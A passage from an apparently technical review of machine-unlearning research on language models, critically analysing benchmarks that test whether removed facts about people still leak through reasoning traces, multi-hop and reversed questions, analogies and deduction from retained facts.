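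Before any unlearning, models answered more accurately when Maharjan and Liu put the name back into the question. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on famous people in technology was 74% with the name and 62% without it. Larger models lost little accuracy on famous people when the name was missing, but much more on obscure ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points on famous actors and 20.6 on little-known ones, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.6 and 16.7 points. A fact is normally harder to recall from a description than from a name, so a model that fails on descriptions after unlearning may also have failed on them before.

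### Musk after unlearning

Maharjan and Liu dealt with this by testing unlearned models only on questions that the original model had answered correctly while naming the person in its reasoning, so the original model scores 100%. They tried several settings for each method and kept those that stopped the model from producing Musk's name in answer to direct questions without making it collapse. They then chose the setting that made the original answers least likely. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the latent entity leakage rate, their term for the percentage of reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its final answer) that contain Musk's name. KL is a term that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's.

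| Method | Direct questions, ROUGE | Musk descriptions, % correct | Retained descriptions, % correct | Traces naming Musk, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.311 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4 | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.282 | 68.8 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| NPO + KL | 0.112 | 64.9 | 75.8 | 92.2 |

The model still named Elon Musk in about nine out of ten traces. In one, it identified Musk from a description of the founder of the Boring Company, then used his name to find the option about SolarCity, a solar company he helped start.

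Much of the drop in accuracy was not specific to Musk, because the model also got about a quarter of the questions about retained people wrong, although the original model had answered all of them correctly. Accuracy on Musk was only 5 to 18 points lower than on those people. Lucky guesses, however, hide some of the forgetting. If the model picked one of the four options at random whenever it couldn't produce the answer, a score of 58% to 69% means that it answered about 45% to 58% of the questions without guessing.

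The percentages for Musk in the table all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 77, so there were probably 77 questions. If so, the best and worst methods differ by eight questions, which is too few to rank the methods. The questions also aren't independent, because pairing about ten facts in every order is enough to produce 77 questions.

### Had the model stopped answering directly?

A leak through descriptions is interesting only if the model has stopped answering direct questions, and the evidence for that is mixed. For the two versions of gradient ascent, ROUGE on direct questions fell by only 13% and 9%. The chosen models may no longer have produced Musk's name, but their answers had otherwise changed little.

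NPO cut the score from 0.311 to 0.112, but it also cut ROUGE on retained questions from 0.272 to 0.102. With a lower learning rate and a single pass through the data, the score on Musk had already dropped to 0.100, although the model still gave the original answers almost the same probability as before. NPO seems to have first changed how the model writes, which lowers ROUGE whether or not the model has lost any facts.

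Perplexity, which rises as the model gives the reference answers less probability, is better evidence that unlearning affected direct questions. Gradient ascent raised it about fiftyfold on the Musk questions and eightfold on the retained ones, while NPO raised it about a thousandfold on the Musk questions and 145-fold on the retained ones. So unlearning made the direct answers about Musk much less likely, and it also damaged answers about other people, though less. Maharjan and Liu describe the result as an illusion of forgetting, in which the methods merely filter the output. That fits the traces, but these models had not cleanly forgotten even the direct answers.

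The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are inconclusive. Its accuracy on Musk fell to between 35% and 40%, not far above chance, and gradient ascent removed his name from its traces entirely. But its accuracy on retained people fell to between 36.5% and 52%, and its perplexity on general text rose from 4.7 to between 27 and 82. Maharjan and Liu attribute the apparent forgetting to damage to the whole model.

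### Does the model need the name?

A model could mention Musk's name in its reasoning without using it to reach the answer. To test this, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told the model not to mention the person's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. They read this as causal evidence that the model uses the name to get from one fact to the other.

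The drop suggests that writing the name helps, but the test lacks a control. An awkward instruction may make a model reason worse whatever the instruction forbids, and a ban on an irrelevant word would have shown how much of the loss this explains. Some loss is also likely whenever someone repeats a test with only the questions a model got right the first time. The reported 63% cannot be exact, since 63% of 50 questions is 31.5. If it is roughly right, it is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could often find the answer without writing the name.

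The standard prompt also encouraged the model to name people, by telling it to guess which real person the question described and by including a worked example whose answer gave Marie Curie's name before the chosen option. A rate of about 90% under these instructions shows that the model could still identify Musk from a description, but not how often it would name him if a user just asked a question about one of his companies.

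### Famous and little-known people

Maharjan and Liu repeated the test on Qwen with other people, using NPO with the KL term. The figures for famous people in technology are those for Musk.

| Field | Famous, % correct | Famous, % named in trace | Little-known, % correct | Little-known, % named in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Tennis | 79.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
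| Acting | 36.6 | 76.7 | 62.5 | 0 |

For little-known people, the model never wrote the name but still chose the right option in 60% to 90% of cases. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model had kept direct associations between the facts. They consider this the greater privacy risk, because a filter that searches the output for a name would find nothing.

A less worrying explanation is that two facts about an obscure engineer may concern the same technology, so a model could match them by topic without having learned anything about the engineer. A model retrained without any text about the engineer might then do equally well, but Maharjan and Liu had no such model for comparison. The samples may also be tiny. Little-known people have only about 8 to 11 questions each in the full set, so if each figure comes from one person, 90% could be nine questions out of ten.

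For the famous actors, by contrast, the model named the right person in 76.7% of traces but chose the right option only 36.6% of the time. It could still identify the person, but that was seldom enough for it to reach the other fact. A name in the trace and a correct answer are therefore separate signs of remaining knowledge.

### A comparison with models that never knew the person

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, make the comparison that *ShadowBench* lacks. They start from European and Californian privacy law, which defines personal information as information that relates to an identifiable person. On their reading, a model that withholds a person's details when given the name still falls short if it can work out who the person is from other evidence.

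Researchers invented 60 people, each with a face, fingerprints, documents and 25 personal attributes, and trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to answer questions about them. They then made the models unlearn five of these people. Because the people are invented, a model's accuracy before this training shows how well it can do without knowing them. At that stage, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL identified the right person in 14% to 27% of cases, perhaps because some of the documents show a name.

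The clearest results come from a version of the MMUnlearner method that changes only selected weights in the language part of the model. The table compares two kinds of questions. Some give the person and ask for an attribute, while others give an attribute, record or image and ask for the person. All figures are percentages of correct answers about the five removed people.

| Model | Question asks for | Never trained on them | Trained | After unlearning |
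|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Attribute | 15.2 | 98.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Person | 27.3 | 68.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Attribute | 10.5 | 98.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Person | 20.9 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Attribute | 8.1 | 98.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Person | 13.6 | 70.0 | 20.0 |

The fair measure is the share of the improvement from training that remained after unlearning. For attributes, this was 30%, 39% and 7% on the three models, from smallest to largest, and for the person's identity it was 33%, 57% and 11%. Identity leaked more on all three models, but the difference was large only on the middle one. The largest model forgot the most, but unlearning also cut its accuracy on the attributes of retained people from 100% to 64%.

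Sun and colleagues found a much wider gap when they looked only at pairs of person and attribute that the trained model could answer in both directions. After unlearning, the three models gave the attribute when asked about the person for 17%, 40% and 4% of these pairs, but named the person when given the attribute for 67%, 100% and 60%. The 4B model still answered about 70% of the identification questions after unlearning that it had answered correctly after training, whether or not the evidence included explicit identifiers.

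But the same method had the opposite effect on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model could no longer name the person for any of the pairs, but it could still give the attribute for 20% of them when given the name. A test that used only descriptions would have missed this leak.

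## Other logical forms, reversed relations and analogies

The questions about Tesla's chief executive and Jack Torrance's author are chains, in which one fact leads to the next. People also reason by elimination, by applying a rule to a case, or by noticing that two names refer to the same thing. A developer could concentrate on chains if removed facts leaked only through them, so Qian and colleagues tested questions of six logical forms.

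### Six ways to reach one fact

The table illustrates the six forms with the fact (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk). In the patterns, → means "if … then", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊢ means "therefore".

| Form | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | $A\to B,\ B\to C\ \vdash\ A\to C$ | Where was Tesla's chief executive born? |
| Rule applied to a case | $A\to B,\ A\ \vdash\ B$ | A listed American company's chief executive must certify its accounts. Which chief executive certifies Tesla's? |
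| Shared identity | $x=y,\ P(x)\ \vdash\ P(y)$ | Who runs the company with the stock symbol TSLA? |
| Intersection | $x\in A,\ x\in B\ \vdash\ x\in A\cap B$ | Which person runs both Tesla and SpaceX? |
| Elimination | $A\lor B,\ \neg A\ \vdash\ B$ | Who has been Tesla's chief executive, apart from Martin Eberhard, Michael Marks and Ze'ev Drori? |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | $A\to B,\ \neg B\ \vdash\ \neg A$ | Tesla's chief executive was born in Pretoria, and Jeff Bezos was not. What follows about Bezos? |

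Four of the forms come from LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning. Qian and colleagues left out its other five because some can be reproduced by combining the chosen forms and the rest only rearrange a statement.

The questions are based on triples from MQuAKE, which were matched in pairs or groups that fitted each form. GPT-4o then turned each match into a question that does not reveal the fact to be forgotten. For example, given that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe, the question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. A second language model broke each question down to check that the original facts could be recovered, and another checked that it had only one right answer. The result was 500 questions of each form, plus a much smaller set about the Harry Potter books.

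Some of the six forms overlap. Chain, rule and backward questions all start from two facts, where the object of one is the subject of the other. Chain and rule scores also tended to move together, and on Qwen3-14B they stayed within 10 points of each other under every unlearning method tested.

### No form always leaks most

Qian and colleagues tried six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors, PALU and attention shifting. PALU evens out the scores of the most likely next tokens at sensitive points in the text. Attention shifting makes the model attend less to important words in the forget set.

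The original models answered 83% to 85% of direct questions but only 61% to 66% of multi-hop ones. Comparing raw accuracy after unlearning would therefore make the multi-hop questions look better forgotten than they were. Qian and colleagues instead measure the share of its earlier accuracy that a model has lost, which they call forget quality:

$$\mathrm{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

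A model that loses every right answer scores 100%, and one that loses none scores zero. A negative score means the model became more accurate.

With task vectors on Llama, forget quality was 63.5% for chains but only 27.6% for questions that required reasoning back from a false consequence. The model kept about a third of its accuracy on chains and nearly three-quarters on the backward questions. With gradient ascent on the same model, the backward questions had the highest forget quality of any form, 88.6%, followed by chains at 82.8%.

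The ranking of question forms also changes from model to model. A lower score means more leakage, and intersection questions were RMU's best form on Llama, at 87.9%, but its worst on Qwen3-14B, at 10.8%. The table summarises all 18 combinations of model and method.

| Form | Average forget quality, % | Lowest | Highest | Leaked more than direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 44.4 | 5.8 | 80.4 | |
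| Chain | 42.7 | −16.3 | 82.8 | 10 of 18 |
| Rule applied to a case | 35.5 | −54.8 | 76.7 | 12 of 18 |
| Shared identity | 47.3 | 18.0 | 82.3 | 11 of 18 |
| Intersection | 53.0 | 10.8 | 87.9 | 5 of 18 |
| Elimination | 38.6 | 4.7 | 81.3 | 12 of 18 |
| Reasoning back | 33.6 | −43.9 | 88.6 | 12 of 18 |

Chains leaked more than direct questions in only 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and average leakage was almost the same for both. The method mattered more. Chains leaked more on all three models with PALU and attention shifting, less on all three with task vectors, and more in four of nine cases with the other three methods. This pattern is much weaker than the one Shah and colleagues found, where accuracy rose with each extra hop for all twelve methods.

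Elimination questions gave the most consistent results. With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, they had the lowest forget quality, or tied for the lowest, in seven of nine cases, and the second lowest in the other two. But with attention shifting, they had the highest forget quality of any form on both Qwen models.

### Why the worst of six exaggerates

Qian and colleagues highlight the form most resistant to unlearning for each model and method. They conclude that testing only direct questions and chains can substantially overestimate how well unlearning works. A developer who needs to block every form has good reason to look at the worst result, since an attacker can try all six. But the worst result is a poor test of whether indirect questions leak more than direct ones, because the worst of six scores will usually be lower than a single score even if the form makes no difference.

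If the direct score and the six indirect scores were random draws from the same distribution, the direct question would leak the most one time in seven. The worst indirect form would therefore leak more than the direct question in about 15 of 18 combinations. The actual count is 17, with one tie. Using the best indirect form instead would appear to prove the opposite, because it leaked less than the direct question in 15 of 18.

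Averaging the six forms avoids this problem. The average was lower than the direct score in 11 of 18 combinations. Overall, the average was 41.8% and the direct score was 44.4%.

The difference is larger than the overall average suggests, though, in the ten combinations where unlearning removed at least half of the model's accuracy on direct questions. The indirect forms had a lower average score in all ten, at 51% overall against 64% for direct questions. In the other eight, unlearning had hardly worked on direct questions either, with an average score of 20%, compared with 30% for the indirect forms.

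Some of this contrast would appear by chance, because combinations chosen for their high direct scores probably owe part of those scores to luck. The contrast still fits Choi and colleagues' results, in which only part of the loss on direct questions carried over to chains. The eight weaker cases suggest that models can also lose indirect answers for reasons unrelated to the removed facts, such as poorer reasoning.

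### Right answers that may not be leaks

Some of the questions may not require the removed fact. In one of the Harry Potter examples, every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and some unnamed person won't. The model can deduce from the wording alone that this person is not Dumbledore's student. The example about Jeff Bezos in the table of forms has the same weakness. If many backward questions are like this, scores on them after unlearning show whether unlearning has damaged the model's ability to reason.

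Three annotators checked 50 questions of each form and gave the MQuAKE set an average of 98.4 out of 100. They judged whether each question could be split into the intended facts, so their check would not have caught questions that can be answered from the information they contain.

Elimination questions have a related problem, because ruling out wrong answers makes guessing easier. If a model answered 65% of them correctly before unlearning and could guess 25% without the fact, even perfect forgetting would give a forget quality of only 62%. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so forms that are easier to guess look more resistant to unlearning.

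The negative scores are also hard to interpret as leaks. With attention shifting on Llama, accuracy rose by more than half on rule questions and by 44% on backward questions. The method had removed only 5.8% of the direct answers, so most of the facts were still available to the model. Accuracy probably rose because the extra training made the model better at these question formats. Choi and colleagues suspected the same when Phi improved on multi-hop questions.

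With PALU, RMU and attention shifting on Llama, forget quality was between 61% and 88% for shared identity, intersection and elimination, but between 6% and 22% for direct questions. It is hard to see why a method would remove a fact about someone under an alias but leave it almost intact under the usual name. It seems more likely that the methods damaged the way the model handles certain questions, and PALU also halved Llama's score on a general reasoning test.

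The breakdown across the six forms has no scores for retained facts, though they would settle much of this. If accuracy on elimination questions fell equally for removed and retained facts, forgetting would not explain the fall. PALU's figures need particular care because Qian and colleagues also report its forget quality on Llama with MQuAKE questions as 93.0%, whereas none of its Llama scores in the breakdown is above 80.6%.

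They found a more consistent difference when they tried three known methods of recovering unlearned answers. In 40 of 54 comparisons, these methods recovered a larger share of multi-hop answers than of direct ones.

### Turning the fact around

None of the six forms simply reverses a fact. A model that no longer answers "Who is the chief executive of Tesla?" may still answer "Which carmaker has Elon Musk as its chief executive?", although both questions are about the same triple. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, argue that unlearning should cover such implicit knowledge as well as the original training examples. They include four kinds of related question: those that rephrase the original, refer to the subject in another way, take one step of reasoning from the fact, or reverse the relation. Their benchmark, UGBench, tests whether forgetting generalises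 to these questions.

Reversal needs a test of its own because of how a language model computes probabilities. For a fixed relation, let $p(o\mid s)$ be the probability of the object given the subject and $p(s\mid o)$ the probability of the subject given the object. In any consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule links the two:

$$p(s\mid o)=\frac{p(o\mid s)\,p(s)}{p(o)}.$$

Making "Elon Musk" a hundred times less likely after a question about Tesla would then also make "Tesla" a hundred times less likely after a question about Musk, as long as $p(s)$ and $p(o)$ stayed the same. But a language model's probabilities don't have to follow this rule. The model computes each one separately from the preceding text, and gradient ascent on the first question lowers only the probability of its target answer, "Elon Musk".

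Learning has the same asymmetry. Models trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. A wrong answer to a reversed question after unlearning is therefore little evidence that the fact was removed, unless the model could answer the question before.

Dahal and colleagues took account of this in *GONE*. They kept only questions that the original model could answer, and they used only direct questions for unlearning, so the reversed ones were new to the model. They drew the reversed questions from Wikidata, where many relations have a single answer in each direction. Only one country has a given capital, for instance, whereas "Which company does Musk run?" has at least two correct answers. They excluded commonsense facts, such as an object's uses, from this part of the test because too many answers would be right.

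The table shows their forgetting scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 1 is complete forgetting. WISE and AlphaEdit are knowledge-editing methods, and in-context unlearning changes the prompt instead of the weights.

| Method | Direct | Rephrased | Reversed | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
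| DPO | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| WISE | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

NPO's forgetting carried over almost completely to rephrased questions but hardly at all to reversed ones. Compared with the original model, its score rose by 0.56 on direct questions, 0.49 on rephrased ones and 0.11 on reversed ones. Unlearned facts also leaked more through reversed questions than through multi-hop questions, although reversed questions involve no second fact. NEDS stopped every multi-hop answer but still let through about a quarter of the reversed ones.

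Five of the eight methods they tested leaked more on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the same five also leaked more on reversed fill-in-the-blank sentences than on direct ones. On ordinary questions, WISE was the clearest exception. Gradient ascent, with or without retain training, leaked about equally in both directions on those questions, but it had removed few of the facts.

Much of in-context unlearning's high score comes from general refusal. The model declined to answer 71.5% of the time, and its score for facts it should have kept fell from 0.73 to 0.27. It still gave a third of the reversed answers.

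The 110 reversed questions and 180 direct ones can't cover exactly the same facts, so some of the difference may come from which facts had a usable reverse. That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as NPO's. But the gap may not generalise, because in Sun and colleagues' results for invented people, the direction that leaked more depended on the model.

Reversed questions are in one way better evidence than chain questions, because they test the removed fact directly. A model may answer a chain question correctly through a shortcut that doesn't use that fact. If it answers reversed questions correctly more often than chance, it still holds the association in at least one direction.

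### Analogies

An analogy leaves the relation unnamed. To answer "Meta is to Mark Zuckerberg as Tesla is to what?", the model has to work out how Meta and Zuckerberg are connected, then find the person connected to Tesla in the same way. Unlearning might fail on such questions because its training examples usually state the relation, with words such as "chief executive" or "runs".

No published experiment seems to have tested an unlearned model with analogies. Qian and colleagues compare seven earlier benchmarks by the kinds of reasoning they contain. Four of them have multi-hop questions of a single logical type, and none has analogies. It is therefore unknown whether analogies draw out more of the unlearned facts than direct questions do, and the results for the other forms give little basis for a guess.

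A removed fact could supply either the answer to an analogy or the relation behind it. In the Meta example it supplies the answer, so the analogy is close to an unusual paraphrase of the direct question. If the pairs change places, as in "Tesla is to Elon Musk as Microsoft is to what?", the removed fact supplies the relation, and the answer is a fact the model should keep. A model that remembers Musk as Tesla's chief executive should name Microsoft's current chief executive, while one that only connects companies with famous people might name Bill Gates. This version is the more interesting test of indirect use because the answer doesn't contain the removed fact.

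Both versions need example pairs that fit only one relation. Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, so a model could reasonably interpret the relation in the first question as "founder of" and answer "Martin Eberhard", who co-founded Tesla. A second pair, with a chief executive who did not found the company, would rule this out.

A fair test would also have to show that the original model could solve each analogy and knew both facts behind it. Analogies would have to be kept out of the unlearning data, as Dahal and colleagues did with their reversed questions. The unlearned model should also be tested on analogies about retained facts, because a model that has become worse at analogies in general will do worse on these as well as on analogies about removed facts. Only the additional loss on removed facts counts as forgetting.

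Simple association is harder to rule out. The model may predict "Elon Musk" after "Tesla" regardless of the earlier text. To check, the tester could replace the first pair with one that has a different relation, such as a company and the city of its headquarters. If the model still answers "Elon Musk", it is recalling a name that often appears near "Tesla" rather than using the analogy. If the test used invented companies and people, the tester could also retrain a model without the removed fact and measure how many answers it still gets right, including by guessing from the type of thing the question asks for.

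## Deducing a removed fact from the facts that remain

A model, or the person questioning it, may be able to deduce an unlearned fact from the facts the model retains. For example, a model made to unlearn who runs Tesla could still work it out if it knows that Elon Musk runs SpaceX and that the two companies share a chief executive. Some researchers count a fact as recoverable only if it follows from the remaining facts by strict rules, while others also count facts that the remaining evidence makes likely.

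### Strict deduction

Suppose a model holds three facts about an invented family: Camila's child is Wyatt, Camila's husband is a man we can call X, and Wyatt's father is also X. One rule connects them:

$$(A, \text{husband}, B)\ \wedge\ (C, \text{father}, B)\ \Rightarrow\ (A, \text{child}, C).$$

If a developer removes only the first fact, it can still be deduced from the remaining facts using the rule. The rule can fail for real families, because Wyatt might be X's son from an earlier marriage, but someone inventing a family can leave out such cases.

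Let $K$ be the set of facts the model holds before unlearning and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K,\mathcal{R})$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and also contains the conclusion of every rule whose premises it contains. To compute it, one applies the rules again and again until they produce nothing new. If $U$ is the set of facts that the model loses through unlearning, the model has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ when

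$$k \notin \Omega(K\setminus U,\ \mathcal{R}).$$

To deeply unlearn that Wyatt is Camila's child, the model also has to lose either the fact about who her husband is or the fact about who his father is. Losing all three facts would also work, but would remove more than necessary. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce, where restoring any one of them would make it deducible again. There are two such sets here, {child, husband} and {child, father}. If the model has also learned that Wyatt's mother is Camila, both sets must include that fact too, because it implies the target on its own.

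In a larger family the routes multiply, and a fact removed to block one route may itself follow from others. The algorithm for finding minimal sets therefore works backwards from the target:

1. Compute the deductive closure, and start a removal list with the target on it.
2. Look at every way of deriving a listed fact from facts in the closure. If none of the premises is on the list, add one.
3. Repeat until every derivation of every listed fact has at least one premise on the list, then keep only the listed facts that the model actually holds.
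4. Go through what is left and put back any fact whose return does not make the target deducible again.

The third step guarantees that the target can no longer be deduced, and the fourth guarantees that the set contains nothing unnecessary. Different choices in the second step produce different sets, so the algorithm runs several times and collects them.

### A family that the models could not forget

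EDU-RELAT, a dataset first released in October 2024, applies these definitions to a network of invented families. It has 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, along with 48 rules. For more than half of the possible targets, the algorithm found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, some of which contain more than ten facts.

The researchers who built it use two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, for whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still gets right. With $\mathcal{M}_k$ for the collection of minimal sets and $U^*$ for the one that gives the highest recall,

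$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U'\in\mathcal{M}_k}\frac{|U\cap U'|}{|U'|}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}.$$

In the three-fact example, a method that removes only the child fact has a recall of one half.

The researchers trained four models until they had memorised the dataset. They picked 55 target facts, five for each of 11 family relationships, and made the models unlearn one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a method called Who's Harry Potter, each at several strengths. The table shows the average accuracy when a method was strong enough to reach a recall of at least 0.8.

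| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama-2 came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 when the researchers required a recall of at least 0.8, and a recall of 0.75 when they required an accuracy of at least 0.8. An accuracy of 0.77 means that the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts in order to remove one. Most of the lost facts were close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. When the researchers required only the target itself to be removed, gradient ascent did so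 without a significant loss of accuracy.

The threshold of 0.8 is also more lenient than the definition of deep unlearning, which strictly requires a recall of 1. If a model has lost four of the five facts in a minimal set and has not lost all of any other minimal set, the target still follows from the facts it retains. However, the measured recall can be slightly too low, because the algorithm doesn't find every minimal set and the model may have lost more of one that the algorithm missed.

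The methods were at a disadvantage, though, because they trained only on the target fact, without information about which supporting facts to remove. Gradient ascent could reach a high recall only if its side effects happened to remove facts about the husband or the father as well. The result is good evidence that a developer can't rely on side effects to block deduction, but it doesn't show how much a developer would lose by first working out a minimal set and removing exactly those facts.

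Who's Harry Potter failed for a reason that makes this clearer. The method trains a copy of the model further on the target, then lowers the probability of any next token that the copy favours more than the original does. A setting $\alpha$ controls how far:

$$P_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max\bigl(P_{\text{copy}} - P_{\text{original}},\,0\bigr).$$

If the extra training doesn't make a token more likely, the second term is zero and $\alpha$ has no effect on that token. Recall stopped at a low level even when $\alpha$ was raised to $10^8$, and the method's poor figures in the table reflect this limit. The method also has fewer side effects on supporting facts, which would help it in most tests of unlearning but hurts it in this one.

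The three stronger methods generally did better on the Llama models than on the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models capture the relations between facts better, so unlearning one fact also affects the right related facts. They didn't test this, and the Llama models may simply have been more robust. In later work they added one-step deductions from MQuAKE's real-world facts. The methods again either left the target fact deducible or removed too many unrelated facts.

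### Evidence that falls short of proof

Real-world facts rarely imply one another as strictly as the family relations in EDU-RELAT. A model might have unlearned that Musk is Tesla's chief executive but retain the facts that he presents its results to investors and signs its official filings. Neither fact implies the removed one, but together they make it a good guess. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a test that includes such clues in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*.

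The targets for each model were 200 real facts that it held with confidence, taken from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million triples drawn largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, each target was checked for a supporting subgraph, meaning the retained triples that form a path of at most three steps from the target's subject to its object.

Nobody can list everything a model holds, so the tester uses the YAGO3-10 database to guide the search. The tester takes the people, places and things within three links of the subject and asks the model about each possible relation between them. The model answers Yes, No or Unknown. Every Yes that is confident enough becomes a new starting point, and at the end the tester discards every triple that is not on a path to the object.

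Wei and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the three answers' probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{i\in\{\text{Yes, No, Unknown}\}} p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and about 1.58 when it considers all three equally likely. They count a triple as held if Yes is the likeliest answer and $H$ is at most 1. At exactly 1, the probability of Yes lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.77, so the threshold lets in some weak beliefs. Before using these probabilities the researchers rescaled them to match how often the model was right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed this badly, as its stated confidence was on average 0.475 away from its actual accuracy before the correction and 0.031 afterwards.

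A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then acts as the judge, receiving the supporting triples with their entropies and scoring from 0 to 5 how well they support the target. It must treat the triples as true and use no knowledge of its own. A score of 0 means no logical path leads to the target, and a score of 3 or more means someone could reasonably infer it. The judge gives a 5 if the model still states the target with confidence, or if several confident paths of two or three steps lead to it.

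Writing $f$ for the judge's score, $G_e$ for the supporting subgraph of target $e$ before unlearning and $G'_e$ for the one afterwards, the unlearning effectiveness score is the average over all targets of

$$\frac{f(G_e,e)-f(G'_e,e)}{f(G_e,e)}.$$

A target whose score drops from 5 to 2 contributes 0.6. A score of 1 means nothing supports any target any longer, zero means unlearning achieved nothing, and a negative score means the targets became easier to infer. For comparison, the researchers also computed the score by showing the judge only the target triple and its entropy, which corresponds to a direct test.

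### The architects of Brookfield Place

One of the facts targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, which is above the threshold. But the model still gave Yes a probability of about 90% when asked whether B+H is known for the company Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.512, up from 0.134) and whether this company owns Brookfield Place (entropy 0.441, up from 0.110). The judge could infer from these two facts that B+H created the complex.

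This is a reasonable guess, but it is much weaker than the deduction about Camila, because an architecture firm known for its work with a property company did not necessarily design every building the company owns. The same two steps would also credit B+H with Brookfield Place in New York, which the company came to own but whose lead architect was César Pelli. The direct fact also had not been removed very thoroughly, since an entropy of 1.127 is compatible with a Yes probability of up to about 72%.

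Some other examples are not really deductions. A model that had unlearned that the goalkeeper Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. still identified him as working there, which for a footballer is nearly the same fact. A direct test with a few paraphrases might have caught this. Bridgewater Township in New Jersey is a better example of deduction. The model no longer confidently placed it in Somerset County, but it placed Bridgewater next to Bernardsville, and Bernardsville in Somerset County.

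### How much effectiveness disappears

Wei and colleagues tested five methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They presented the targets either as sentences or in the test's question format, and changed either all the weights or only a small set of added ones (LoRA), for a total of 40 combinations. The effectiveness score fell in all of them when the judge was given the supporting facts, and in 33 it fell by at least 20%.

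A fall was almost guaranteed. If the model still holds the target triple, that triple is part of the supporting subgraph, so the judge receives all the evidence from the direct test and usually more, and extra evidence is unlikely to make a fact harder to infer. The size of the fall is what matters, but percentages are a poor guide to it, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of 2,000 neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

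| Model, method and format | Direct score | With supporting facts | Fall, % | Neighbouring answers unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent, sentences | −0.020 | −0.093 | 365 | 96.4 |
| Llama, NPO with LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 94 | 98.9 |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 24 | 84.8 |
| Llama, NPO with LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 15 | 93.6 |
| Llama, SCRUB, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 31 | 14.5 |
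| Qwen, SCRUB, questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 2 | 60.7 |

(NegGrad+ is a form of gradient ascent with retain training. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the removed facts and keeps them close on the retained ones.)

The 365% fall in the first row is a change of 0.073 on a scale where 1 is complete forgetting. The direct score was already slightly below zero, so there was no forgetting for the supporting facts to undo. The direct score was below 0.2 in 23 of the 40 combinations, so percentage falls in those combinations mean very little.

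In the 12 combinations where unlearning removed at least half of the direct support, the average score fell from about 0.80 on the direct test to 0.68 with supporting facts. The typical fall was around 15%, and only five combinations fell by at least 20%. Most of these models were also heavily damaged, which destroys supporting facts along with everything else and so makes the fall look smaller. Only two kept at least 80% of their neighbouring answers, and their scores fell by 24% and 15%. Supporting facts therefore reversed roughly a fifth of the gain where unlearning had clearly worked on the direct question and left the rest of the model in fair shape, though this estimate rests on only two cases.

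How much of a removed fact can be deduced also depends on how much weak evidence the test includes. When Wei and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold, so that only triples the model held with more confidence counted, the measured effectiveness of unlearning rose. They conclude that low-confidence facts leak information and that a test should include them. One could equally say that part of the effect comes from facts the model holds with little confidence.

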